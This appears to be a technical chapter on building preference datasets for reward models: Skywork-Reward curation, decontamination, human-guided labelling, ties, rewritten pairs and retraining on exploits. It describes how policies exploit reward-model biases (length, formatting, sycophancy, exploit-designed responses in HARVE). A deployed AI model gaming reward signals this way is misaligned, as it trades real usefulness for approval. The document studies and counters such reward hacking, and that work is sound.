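*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that a small selected dataset can beat a much larger one. The team combined seven public datasets into 378,000 pairs and cut them down to about 80,000. Magpie, a family of four synthetic datasets, supplied 93% of the original pairs. For each Magpie pair, the team averaged the scores that the open reward model ArmoRM had given the two responses. They kept the top 30% of pairs for mathematics, the top 30% for coding and the top 10% for everything else. ArmoRM tended to rate responses from a smaller model above those from larger ones, so the researchers subtracted a small amount from the smaller model's scores by hand.

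They chose safety comparisons by trial and error. An early version of the reward model already handled ordinary harmful requests well, so they kept only the pairs with deliberately deceptive prompts. Training on all of these improved safety but did more harm to general performance. They then kept only the pairs that the early model already judged correctly, which improved safety with little loss of general performance. Their next project took the opposite approach and concentrated on a model's mistakes.

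| RewardBench accuracy | 8B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| 700,000 pairs from an earlier public mixture | 86.9% | 88.1% |
| All 378,000 pairs | 91.8% | 92.6% |
| Selected 80,000 pairs | 92.5% | 93.8% |

Selecting from the 378,000 pairs added only about one point. Most of the advantage over the 700,000-pair mixture came from using different sources. Liu and colleagues later raised the scores to 95.5% and 96.8% with more filtering, but held back those models because they could not tell whether the gains reflected better rewards or overfitting to the benchmark. All of these figures are for test accuracy.

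The dataset was also less clean than its reputation suggests. Magpie still supplied 73% of the selected pairs, and in those pairs the response labelled as better was the one ArmoRM had scored higher. As the previous section noted, ArmoRM strongly favours bold text, and careful selection of pairs cannot remove a bias that runs through their labels.

### Removing overlap with the test set

If training prompts also appear in a benchmark, a reward model may score well because it has memorised them. Decontamination removes these prompts from the training data. This makes the benchmark a fairer test, but there is no general reason to expect it to improve the reward model.

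RewardBench's maintainers told Liu and colleagues that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the benchmark. They suspected that the language model behind one part of Magpie had been trained on the benchmark's prompts and reproduced them. A script that detects shared runs of words found 5,402 such prompts in the 80,000-pair dataset and 15,349 in the 700,000-pair mixture. Liu and colleagues removed most of them and released a second version of the smaller dataset with about 77,000 pairs.

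Removing the contamination raised RewardBench accuracy from 92.5% to 93.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 93.8% to 94.3% for the larger one, although contamination normally inflates scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with the benchmark's. However, *Skywork-Reward-V2* later reported that accuracy on RM-Bench fell between the two versions, from 71.8% to 64.7% for the smaller model and from 68.5% to 67.6% for the larger one. The removed pairs may have taught the smaller model something useful, or its drop may be due to chance variation in retraining.

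### How Skywork-Reward-V2 combined human and AI labels

The same group's next project started with 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources. Language models had written some or all of the text in over 99% of them. People could check only a tiny share of the comparisons, so the researchers used human labels to guide AI judges and reward models, which checked the rest.

The project first had language models describe each pair in a smaller pool. The descriptions recorded the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what qualities the user probably wanted, and how an annotator should decide. The project then ran eight rounds of the following steps, covering just under a million pairs.

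1. Human annotators labelled some pairs under a strict protocol. For factual questions they had to use a search engine, and for code they had a language model run the program. They could consult AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves, and they discarded pairs they could not decide. The researchers call these labels gold, which is a different use of the word from gold reward.
2. The researchers trained a reward model on labels from AI judges, called silver labels, and tested it on the gold pairs. For each gold pair, they recorded p, the probability that the reward model gave to the human choice.
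3. For each gold pair, they retrieved k similar pairs from the unchecked pool. The number was larger when the reward model had done badly.
4. AI judges labelled the retrieved pairs. Their instructions included up to eight similar gold pairs as examples. Several models judged each pair, some of them more than once, and the researchers combined the answers into a new silver label for the next round.

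The rule for k is

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

If the reward model gives the human choice a probability of 0.6, the rule retrieves four pairs (8 × 0.4 = 3.2, rounded up). At a probability of 0.95 the rule retrieves one pair, and if the reward model prefers the wrong response, the rule retrieves eight. Each mistake therefore brings in at least twice as many new comparisons as any correct answer, which concentrates labelling on the kinds of pair the reward model gets wrong. This differs from the undirected data collection behind the logarithmic law in an earlier section. However, the rule finds mistakes only on pairs that resemble the gold ones, and the responses in those pairs did not come from a policy trained against this reward model.

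The researchers processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs automatically. They did not relabel a pair if the best reward model from the earlier rounds agreed with its existing label, which required only a probability above 0.5. If the reward model disagreed, AI judges chose the label, again with gold examples to refer to. The researchers also trained a separate reward model on the human-verified pairs alone. A pair stayed in the dataset only if its label agreed with this gold reward model and with either the AI judges or the best reward model. About 26 million pairs passed and 14 million did not. For an experimental version, the researchers reversed labels in the rejected pool and trained on those pairs as well.

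Before training, any pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt was removed. A stricter search, which also checked the responses and looked for runs as short as five words, found no further real overlap. Such searches can still miss a paraphrased prompt.

Fewer than 20 people labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. That comes to roughly 100,000 pairs, or about 0.25% of the 40 million.

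### What each part contributed

The researchers measured the contribution of each part by the reward model's average accuracy across several benchmarks, so the results in this subsection all concern test accuracy. In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting set brought almost no improvement. Accuracy kept rising when they added curated pairs from the same pool, so the larger amount of data cannot fully explain the gain. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on only 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of that version, beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

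Another experiment followed the eight rounds with and without human guidance.

| Average benchmark score | Starting set | After round 1 | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No curation | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| AI judges and reward model, removing pairs | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| AI judges and reward model, also reversing labels | 70.5 | 71.0 | 74.5 |
| With human guidance, removing pairs | 71.0 | 74.0 | 79.0 |
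| With human guidance, also reversing labels | 73.0 | 77.0 | 83.0 |

By the last round, reversing labels had added four points with human guidance and almost nothing without it. The earlier calculation predicts this, since reversal helps only when the check is accurate.

In a separate test of a single round, curation by AI judges alone improved the reward model by only 0.1 points, while human curation improved it by 2.3. Giving the AI judges similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points over plain AI annotation. In the eight-round experiment, AI judges without people improved the reward model by about three points, far less than the full method did. The judges in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may need less help.

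The value of human labels depended heavily on what the annotators had to work with. Starting from a reward model that scored 71.0, the researchers tried three arrangements:

| What annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The AI-written description and guideline as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

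The same people labelled a different set of pairs in each arrangement. Reward models trained on the three sets beforehand differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 may be due to chance, but the gain of 3.2 is much too large for that. Giving people the means to check the answers therefore helped far more than asking them which answer they preferred. This fits the earlier finding that people under time pressure often accept persuasive wrong answers.

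The researchers also compared several labelling methods against the original gold labels. On objective questions, AI judges agreed with the gold labels 75% of the time when working alone and 93% with human guidance and retrieved examples. People without AI tools agreed 81% of the time. The comparison favours the combined method, though, because people with access to AI tools produced the gold labels.

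### The change in resistance to style

The clearest improvement was on the hard part of RM-Bench. The table compares two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, one trained on the 77,000 decontaminated pairs and the other on the 26 million curated pairs.

| RM-Bench accuracy | Skywork-Reward, second version | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: style favours the better response | 70.5% | 97.0% |
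| Normal: similar style | 74.2% | 95.0% |
| Hard: style favours the worse response | 49.3% | 86.5% |

The older model did no better than chance when style and correctness conflicted. This may be partly because it relied on ArmoRM's labels. The newer model still scored 8.5 points lower on the hard part than on the normal part, compared with a drop of 24.9 points for the older one.

The newer dataset is more than 300 times larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of curation. But size alone is unlikely to explain the difference. When the researchers trained a reward model on all the popular public datasets combined, without curation, it scored 70.2% on RM-Bench overall, compared with 92.8% for the curated model. The base model also mattered. An 8-billion-parameter model from the Qwen3 family, trained on the same 26 million pairs, reached only 70.1% on the hard part.

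### Whether filtering by agreement entrenches bias

If a reward model used to choose its successor's training data has a bias, it will reject the labels that contradict that bias. In the earlier example of equally good responses, annotators preferred the longer one 60% of the time. A filter that always favours length would keep those labels and reject the other 40%, so the longer response would win every remaining comparison. Reversing the rejected labels instead of removing them would have the same effect and leave a larger dataset. A later reward model would then learn a much stronger preference for length than the original labels supported, and would look very accurate on data filtered in the same way.

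A second filter helps only if its biases differ from those of the first. To test this, the researchers took random samples of the pairs each filter had kept or reversed and asked people whether they agreed with the labels.

| Filter | Agreement on kept labels | Agreement on reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork model, 8B | 69% | 57% |
| Older Skywork model, 27B | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
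| Best model from the eight rounds | 78% | 79% |
| Gold reward model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models together | 86% | 92% |

The evidence largely supports the objection for the older models. People accepted only about 60% of these models' reversals, and combining the two models did not help, probably because both had learned from the same 80,000 pairs. The filter built on human-verified labels was much more accurate, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* concludes that this filter reduces systematic errors instead of amplifying them.

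That conclusion is reasonable for the average pair. The results on the hard part of RM-Bench also support it, since a filter that entrenched a preference for length or formatting should have lowered those scores. But an overall agreement rate can hide a bias that affects only a few pairs, and the earlier formatting experiments showed that a few can be enough to bias a reward model. If people would reject 8% of the reversals across the whole pool of 14 million pairs, more than a million reversed labels would be wrong, and their effect would depend on whether the errors are scattered or all favour one kind of response. The people who checked the samples could also share a bias with the people who made the gold labels. The researchers acknowledge that they did not verify the reversed pool thoroughly and that some biases from the filtering models are unavoidable.

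An outside test still showed weaknesses. *HARVE* (2026) evaluated eight open reward models, including one from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, on pairs of a good response and one designed to exploit reward models. The models' average rates of preferring the good response ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%, but every model did poorly on at least one type of exploit. One older model chose correctly in only 21% of pairs for a type called hedge stripping. Like RM-Bench, this test uses prepared responses, so it measures accuracy rather than what a policy would learn to do.

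### Results for trained policies

Skywork-Reward-V2 also reports scores for two policies, each trained by reinforcement learning against a different reward model. Each score below is an average of four sets of results from benchmarks in which language models judge open-ended answers.

| Reward model used for training | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen2.5 7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 33.2 | 40.0 |
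| Older Skywork model, 8B | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Older Skywork model, 27B | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4B | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Training against the older 8-billion-parameter reward model made the Llama policy worse, even though that reward model scored 93.1% on RewardBench. The 4-billion-parameter model from the new series scored almost the same, 93.4%, and improved both policies. This is good evidence that the new reward models are more useful for training, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from better curation and how much from more data.

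The human evaluation in the same work covered only the reward models. On a private set of comparisons, the best new 8-billion-parameter model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. No human judged the trained policies' answers, so a preference shared by the reward model and the AI judges could account for some of the improvement.

The HelpSteer datasets gave more mixed results. PPO with the HelpSteer2 reward model raised a policy's score on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench only from 7.96 to 8.13, and its TruthfulQA score fell from 60.3% to 56.3%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format TruthfulQA uses. A reward model trained on HelpSteer3's English pairs raised a policy's Arena-Hard score from 62.4 to 87.0. The reward model trained on the multilingual pairs scored higher on RM-Bench (82.4%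 against 79.9%) but raised the policy's Arena-Hard score only to 69.8. Each policy also trained on prompts from its own reward model's dataset, so the gap may not be due to the reward models alone.

None of these experiments tracked a policy's quality as optimisation increased to find where it peaks. *Skywork-Reward-V2* comes closest, with a best-of-n test on questions with known correct answers. Accuracy kept rising with the number of candidates in every case except one, a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model on difficult science questions. But the benchmark provides only 32 responses per question, far fewer than the 60,000 in Gao and colleagues' experiment, so the test provides little evidence about heavier optimisation.

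## Adding pairs that separate quality from its correlates

Selecting and relabelling only work with existing comparisons. If length and quality rise together in most of them, the reward model has little evidence about which one led to the preference. Developers can supply that evidence by adding pairs in which length and quality do not rise together.

### What deletion leaves behind

Suppose annotators label 1,600 pairs, ignoring length and picking the better response 75% of the time. Fuller answers are often better, so in 1,200 of these pairs the better response is also the longer one.

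| | Better response is longer | Better response is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Better response wins | 900 | 300 |
| Worse response wins | 300 | 100 |

The longer response wins 1,000 times, or 62.5% of the time. A developer who takes this for bias might delete 400 of those 1,000 pairs at random, so that longer and shorter responses win equally often. About 540 of the 900 pairs where the longer response was better would remain, along with about 60 of the 100 where it was worse. The better response would then win 64% of the time when it is longer (540 of 840) and 83% of the time when it is shorter (300 of 360).

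A reward model that can recognise quality fits the original labels best when it gives 1.10 points for quality and none for length. On the balanced labels, the best fit still gives 1.10 points for quality but subtracts 0.51 for length. The deletion created this penalty, since the annotators had no length bias. With β = 0.1, the penalty favours the shorter of two equally good responses by 165 to 1.

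Length and quality are also still correlated after the deletion, since the better response is the longer one in 70% of the remaining pairs. Balancing deletes more of the data when the correlation is stronger, and it would delete the whole dataset if the longer response won every comparison. It also works only for features that someone has thought to measure.

The developer can instead add pairs of equally good responses that differ in length, labelling the longer response as preferred in half of them and the shorter in the other half. Adding these pairs leaves the best fit to the original 1,600 pairs unchanged, at 1.10 for quality and zero for length. These pairs remove credit for length itself, but a longer answer can still score higher if it says more.

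### How ties weaken a learned preference

Ties also help when annotators really are biased, though more slowly. In the earlier example of equally good responses, the longer one won 60% of the time. If a developer adds m ties to n such pairs, the reward model's best estimate of the chance that the longer response wins becomes

(0.6n + 0.5m) / (n + m)

| Ties per original pair | Estimated chance that the longer response wins | Score lead | Odds in the policy (β = 0.1) | Share of longer responses |
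|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.405 | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| 1 | 55% | 0.201 | 7 to 1 | 88% |
| 4 | 52% | 0.080 | 2 to 1 | 69% |
| 9 | 51% | 0.040 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |

Even one tie per pair makes a large difference, but it takes nine to bring the policy back to the annotators' 60%. A weaker KL penalty would require more ties.

This is an unfavourable case for ties, because only length explains the labels. If the longer response is also the better one in every original pair, ties can settle whether the model rewards length or quality. The model fits the ties best when it gives no reward for length, and rewarding quality can still account for all the original labels. In principle, a handful of ties would be enough. In practice, the number still matters, because training stops before the model reaches the best fit and length is easier to detect than quality.

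### Responses written for other prompts

The cheapest source of new pairs is the existing dataset. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM* (short for robust reward model), combine each prompt and its two responses with the four responses from two other randomly chosen prompts. Each original pair yields 14 new ones:

- In eight pairs, one response answers the prompt and the other answers a different prompt. The relevant response wins, even if annotators had originally rejected it.
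- In six pairs, neither response answers the prompt. These are ties.

If the prompt asks who the South African president is, a short correct answer beats a long, neatly formatted recipe borrowed from another prompt, and two borrowed recipes tie however different their formatting. A reward model that relies on appearance will get many of these pairs wrong. Curators don't have to list the spurious features, because the borrowed responses already differ in length, format and stock phrases.

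Most of the new pairs are too easy to be useful. Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on 700,000 public pairs and ran it on a random half of the new ones. They kept a pair only if the predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the correct value, which is 1 or 0 for a win and 0.5 for a tie. The kept pairs and the original data together made 2.4 million training examples. Their reward model, built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, reads both responses together and predicts which is better, instead of scoring each one separately. The preferred response was longer in about 60% of the original pairs, and the enlarged dataset was much closer to an even split.

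Test accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The gain came from difficult chat comparisons (51.5% to 65.6%) and safety (78.5% to 83.9%), while reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The researchers suggest that spurious features matter less in mathematics and code, where developers can use checkable answers instead. That may explain why reasoning accuracy didn't improve, but not why it fell.

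The researchers also used both reward models to choose responses and to train policies. For the DPO results below, the starting policy generated five responses to each prompt, and the reward model scored them to select the best and worst as a training pair. The results show win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, with and without a correction for length.

| Method | Reward model | Win rate, corrected | Win rate, uncorrected | Average length (characters) |
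|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | Standard | 36.9% | 50.1% | 3,072 |
| Best of 8 | RRM | 47.7% | 53.2% | 1,770 |
| Best of 64 | Standard | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
| Best of 64 | RRM | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |
| DPO | Standard | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| DPO | RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |
| DPO | RRM without ties | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |

The corrected win rates rose much more than the uncorrected ones, so much of the improvement is in giving similarly good answers in fewer words. This is still a real gain, because the uncorrected judge preferred the shorter answers slightly more often even though it tends to favour long ones. Going from 8 to 64 candidates also helped RRM far more than the standard model, as expected if RRM has fewer exploitable errors, although 64 candidates is still light optimisation.

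Removing the ties made almost no difference. The policy trained without them scored slightly higher on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench (8.44 against 8.31). Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from the pairs whose losing response was irrelevant, and RRM is only weak evidence that ties help.

In another test, the researchers planted a bias by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses in the training data. They then added the opening to between 5% and 50% of the candidates for best-of-n sampling. RRM selected responses with the opening less often than the standard model did. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports that another group also found the method effective.

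Responses borrowed from other prompts can only correct for features that don't depend on the prompt. RRM's pairs probably do little about sycophancy, because a sycophantic response agrees with what the user has just said, and that agreement is lost when the response is paired with a different prompt.

### Rewriting a response to add one feature

If a developer already knows which feature the reward model overrates, a language model can write the missing comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried this for the five features they had measured, on the same four reward models. They looked for training pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it, and kept the original preferred response as the preferred one. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature and trained the reward models further on them.

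The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | Change in preference for responses with the feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
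| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

The method clearly worked for vagueness and jargon. It also reduced the models' preference for length, but the study is too small to show whether this increased their agreement with people. Average accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. One round of training on the combined pairs for length, jargon and vagueness reduced all three preferences and lowered RewardBench accuracy by about 0.9%. The preference for the longer version fell by about 15 points to 45.2%, still well above people's. The study trained no policies, so all of these results concern test accuracy.

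For structure and sycophancy, the extra pairs seem to have done slight harm. The models had scored neither feature more highly than people did, so there was no excess to remove. This kind of overcorrection is likely because the added feature appears only in losing responses, so nothing in these pairs limits the penalty for it.

Labelling the original and rewritten responses as a tie would train the reward model to ignore the feature that differs between them, which isn't always right. People usually preferred the version without jargon, so a reward model that ignored jargon would still rate responses containing it too highly. Before labelling the new pairs, a developer needs to know whether people like, dislike or are indifferent to the feature when everything else is equal.

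The rewriting can also change more than the intended feature. A request for jargon may make the answer longer or less accurate, and then the pair no longer isolates jargon. In these training pairs, GPT-4o rewrote only the losing response, so the reward model could learn to penalise GPT-4o's phrasing. That shortcut is unlikely to explain the improvements on vagueness and jargon, because GPT-4o rewrote both responses in the test pairs, but a policy trained with the reward model might still be penalised for similar phrasing.

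### Rewriting along named qualities

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that requires a list of what makes an answer good instead of a list of biases. A language model proposes these qualities, such as factual accuracy or relevance, then rewrites an existing answer to be better or worse in one of them. Crome labels the better version as preferred. These pairs are meant to make the reward model sensitive to each quality.

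The researchers accept that changing the intended feature may change others too, since a clearer explanation, for example, may also be longer. They therefore reuse the same two answers under an unrelated prompt and label them a tie. The clearer, longer answer is still preferred under the original prompt, but its extra length gives it no advantage under the unrelated one. They do the same with the original preference pairs, to cover spurious features unrelated to the listed qualities. As in RRM, they filter the new pairs with a reward model trained on the original data, and keep only those it gets wrong or predicts with low confidence for training.

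On RewardBench, Crome improved average accuracy by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning, where RRM had lost accuracy. Crome's degraded answers may help with reasoning because their inserted mistakes give the reward model examples of subtle errors, which answers to a different prompt do not provide.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested Crome in best-of-n selection on RewardBench's prompts, a safety test and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Crome beat the baseline reward models across the values of n they tried. They take this as a sign that Crome also resists rare spurious features, which tend to appear only when there are many candidates.

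Crome's weak point is its list of qualities. If the language model lists thoroughness as a quality and produces it by adding paragraphs, the new pairs will train the reward model to favour length. Labelling two answers a tie when they are paired with an unrelated prompt offers only partial protection, because the reward model can learn to favour long answers when they are on topic and ignore length when they are not. Language models also tend towards sycophancy, which is another reason for people to check the list.

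### Two sources of reliance on a spurious feature

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, explain mathematically how a spurious feature gains weight and propose ties as the remedy. Take two features, quality and length, and subtract the rejected response's values from the preferred response's. When score differences are small, the length weight that fits the labels best is approximately

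length weight = 2 × (Q × μ_length − C × μ_quality) / (Q × L − C²)

The two μ terms are the average differences in length and quality. Q and L are the average squared differences in quality and length, and C is the average product of the two differences. For DPO, the result must also be divided by β.

In the formula, the reward model can rely on length for two reasons. The first is mean bias, where preferred responses are longer on average, so μ_length is not zero. The second is correlation leakage, where length and quality vary together, so C is not zero and some of the weight that belongs to quality shifts to length.

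The 1,600 pairs from the start of this section show how the mean bias and the leakage interact. If each difference counts as +1 or −1, Q and L both equal 1. In the original data, μ_quality is 0.5, μ_length is 0.25 and C is 0.5. The two terms inside the brackets are then both 0.25, so they cancel and the length weight is zero. The deletion balanced length, which removed the mean bias that had offset the leakage. After it, μ_length is zero, μ_quality and C are both 0.4, and the length weight is −0.38 (the exact value was −0.51).

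Moya and colleagues prove that either source generally produces a nonzero weight. Collecting more pairs of the same kind does not help, because it leaves all these averages unchanged. The original 1,600 pairs are an exception. Their terms cancel because the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and depend only on quality, which the reward model can measure exactly. In practice, annotators respond to length and reward models measure quality imperfectly, so length still helps to predict the labels and keeps a nonzero weight.

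### Training on ties alone

Moya and colleagues' tie training adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features and labels each pair at random, without changing the loss function. Suppose the reward model scores the longer response in a tie two points higher. Training widens the gap with a strength of 0.12 if the random label favours the longer response, and narrows it with a strength of 0.88 if the label favours the shorter one. On average the gap shrinks, and the average effect approaches zero as the gap does. Unlike the rewritten pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues used, ties cannot make the model penalise a feature it previously rewarded.

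For a simple case, the researchers derive how far ties reduce the spurious weight. The weight shrinks at least to this fraction of its former size:

α × λ / (α × λ + (1 − α) × σ²)

Here α is the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, λ is the average squared difference in the spurious feature within those pairs, and σ² is the same quantity for the ties. If λ and σ² are equal, one tie per ordinary pair halves the weight, as in the length example. If the responses in each tie differ in length by twice as much as those in ordinary pairs, σ² is four times λ, and one tie per ordinary pair cuts the weight to a fifth, the same reduction as four ties per ordinary pair when σ² equals λ.

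In an experiment with a small neural network, the researchers reversed the spurious correlation at test time. Without ties, accuracy stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70%. The design favours this result, because the strongest spurious feature was much less noisy than the quality features and by far the easiest to learn.

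They also trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 with DPO to choose the better of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which was better. Seven irrelevant details, including street number, building age and lobby size, correlated almost perfectly with quality in the 5,000 training pairs. They then tested the model with this correlation intact, removed and reversed.

| Training data | Correlation intact | Removed | Reversed |
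|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With 30% ties, irrelevant details still following quality | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With 30% ties, irrelevant details as different as possible | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The models trained with ties had more training data in total, but those in the last two rows had equal numbers of ties, so the difference between them comes from the kind of tie. In a separate series of runs, making ties 10% of the data raised accuracy on the reversed test by 11.4 points. Raising their share to 50% brought the total gain to 22.3 points.

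These are test accuracies on a synthetic task. The hotel model is a trained policy, but it only chose between two descriptions that a program had written. These experiments do not show that ties stop a policy from writing padded or flattering answers under heavy optimisation.

### Where reliable ties come from

A program can compute that two hotels are equally good, but it is harder to establish that two essays are. In a post about their paper, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, the researchers suggest asking a language model to change a response in many ways without changing its quality, then having people or AI judges verify the result. They also point out that some companies let annotators mark two responses as equally good but then discard those pairs. Developers don't need to identify the spurious features, as long as the tied responses differ in them.

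Discarded ties from the annotators who supplied the original preferences can reduce a reward model's reliance on features those annotators ignore, but not on features that sway them. Suppose the annotators unconsciously give a longer response a bonus of 0.405 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. When they call a long and a short response equal, the long one is actually worse by 0.405 points. A reward model that has learned the same bonus will also score the two responses equally, so training on these ties won't reduce the bonus.

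Better judges can help with the rest. In a reply to a reader of the post, the researchers agree that if the best available judge is careful but imperfect, ties cannot make the model better than that judge. Ties can still reduce the weight the model gives to features that impress only a hasty judge. The researchers think labelling nearly equal responses at random is safer than asking the careful judge which is slightly better, because a spurious feature is most likely to tip the judge's decision when the real difference is small.

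### Choosing the most useful ties

Making and checking ties costs money, and some ties are more useful than others. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of choosing them. Both begin with a model trained only on ordinary pairs.

The more expensive rule estimates each tie's influence, which is how much training on it would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. This depends on the strength of the tie's push and on its direction. Some ties push the wrong way and would increase the reliance. The cheaper rule only looks at how differently the trained model scores the two responses and keeps the ties with the largest gaps. If the gap is zero, the tie has no effect. Under simplifying assumptions, a tie's expected value is proportional to

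gap × tanh(gap / 2)

so a tie with a gap of 2 is worth about 12 times as much as one with a gap of 0.5.

The researchers tested both rules on a similar hotel task and on a task with emoji. In the emoji task, the safe response to a prompt was always preferred, and during training it usually contained more emoji. To make a tie, they paired a safe response with a copy without emoji. The figures below are accuracies with the spurious correlation reversed.

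| | Hotels | Emoji |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ties chosen at random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| 500 ties with the largest gaps | 92.1% | 68.4% |

300 ties with large gaps did better than 750 random ones on hotels, and 500 did better than 750 on emoji. The rule that needs less computation matched the other on hotels and beat it on emoji, so the extra computation gave no advantage.

Selecting ties by score gap carries a risk that these tasks could not reveal, because the researchers built every pair to be a true tie. A reward model might score two supposedly equal responses far apart because one really is better. If fallible judges had assembled the pool, the pairs with the largest gaps would include many of these false ties, and training on them would push the reward model to ignore real differences in quality. The paper assumes a reliable pool and leaves open how to build one.

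### Reweighting the pairs a developer already has

Some existing pairs already separate quality from style, and giving them more weight may do some of the work of new ones. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, estimate which pairs to favour. They start from a 9-billion-parameter reward model trained on the second version of the Skywork-Reward dataset. They sample many slightly altered versions of its parameters that still fit the data reasonably well. Across these versions, they record how the loss on each training pair varies together with the loss on a benchmark. The result is the pair's susceptibility:

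susceptibility = −covariance(benchmark loss, pair's loss − average training loss)

A negative susceptibility means that giving the pair more weight should lower the benchmark loss. The researchers aim for a lower loss on the hard part of RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong answer, and a higher loss on the easy part. They use the susceptibilities to calculate weights for the pairs that should produce this change, then train a new reward model with those weights.

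| Test accuracy | Ordinary training | Target based on three difficulty levels | Target also separating five subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| RM-Bench, normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RM-Bench, overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

With the simpler target, the reward model gained 14.2 points on the hard part and lost 14.0 on the easy part. It became much less dependent on style but no better at recognising correct answers, as the normal part shows. The more detailed target improved overall accuracy on RM-Bench but lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points. Because RM-Bench was used both to define the target and to measure success, the decline on RewardBench 2 deserves more attention than its size suggests.

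Each weight belongs to a single training pair, so the researchers could trace side effects back to the data. One side effect of the simpler target was a sharp drop in accuracy on safety-related prompts that a model should answer rather than refuse. The researchers found that a small class of pairs caused most of this drop, and confirmed it by removing the effect of those pairs. The same weights also reduced style bias in 2-billion- and 27-billion-parameter models from the same family without recalculation, and worked partly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. This suggests that the weights reflect properties of the data as well as of one model.

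Reweighting requires an existing benchmark that exposes the bias, though nobody has to describe the bias. It also cannot add comparisons that are missing from the dataset.

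## Retraining on the exploits a policy finds

The methods so far settle the comparisons before any policy trains against the reward model. A developer can also let a policy search for the reward model's mistakes and then correct the ones it finds. This takes four steps:

1. Train the policy against the current reward model.
2. Look through its high-scoring responses for bad ones.
3. Compare the bad responses with better answers to the same prompts.
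4. Add these comparisons to the dataset, retrain the reward model and repeat.

The logarithmic law in an earlier section assumes that nobody looks for the reward model's mistakes when choosing pairs. Here, optimising the policy against the reward model exposes them. An overrated response that the starting policy almost never writes may make up most of the output after heavy optimisation, so annotators are unlikely to miss it.

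### Why old comparisons go out of date

Suppose the quality of an answer is −(L − 3)², where L is its length in hundreds of words, so the ideal length is 300 words. A reward model that can only add or subtract a fixed amount per hundred words is trained on answers of 100 and 200 words, and correctly learns that the longer one is 3 points better. Training then pushes the policy towards answers of 400 and 500 words. There the longer answer is 3 points worse, but the reward model still scores it 3 points higher. More labels on short answers would not correct this error, because longer answers are better in that range.

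Real reward models are far more flexible, but Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the problem remains whenever a reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly. With unlimited labels, training finds the model that fits best on the starting policy's responses. That model is generally not the best fit for the responses the policy produces later, so even unlimited data and training may not lead to the best policy.

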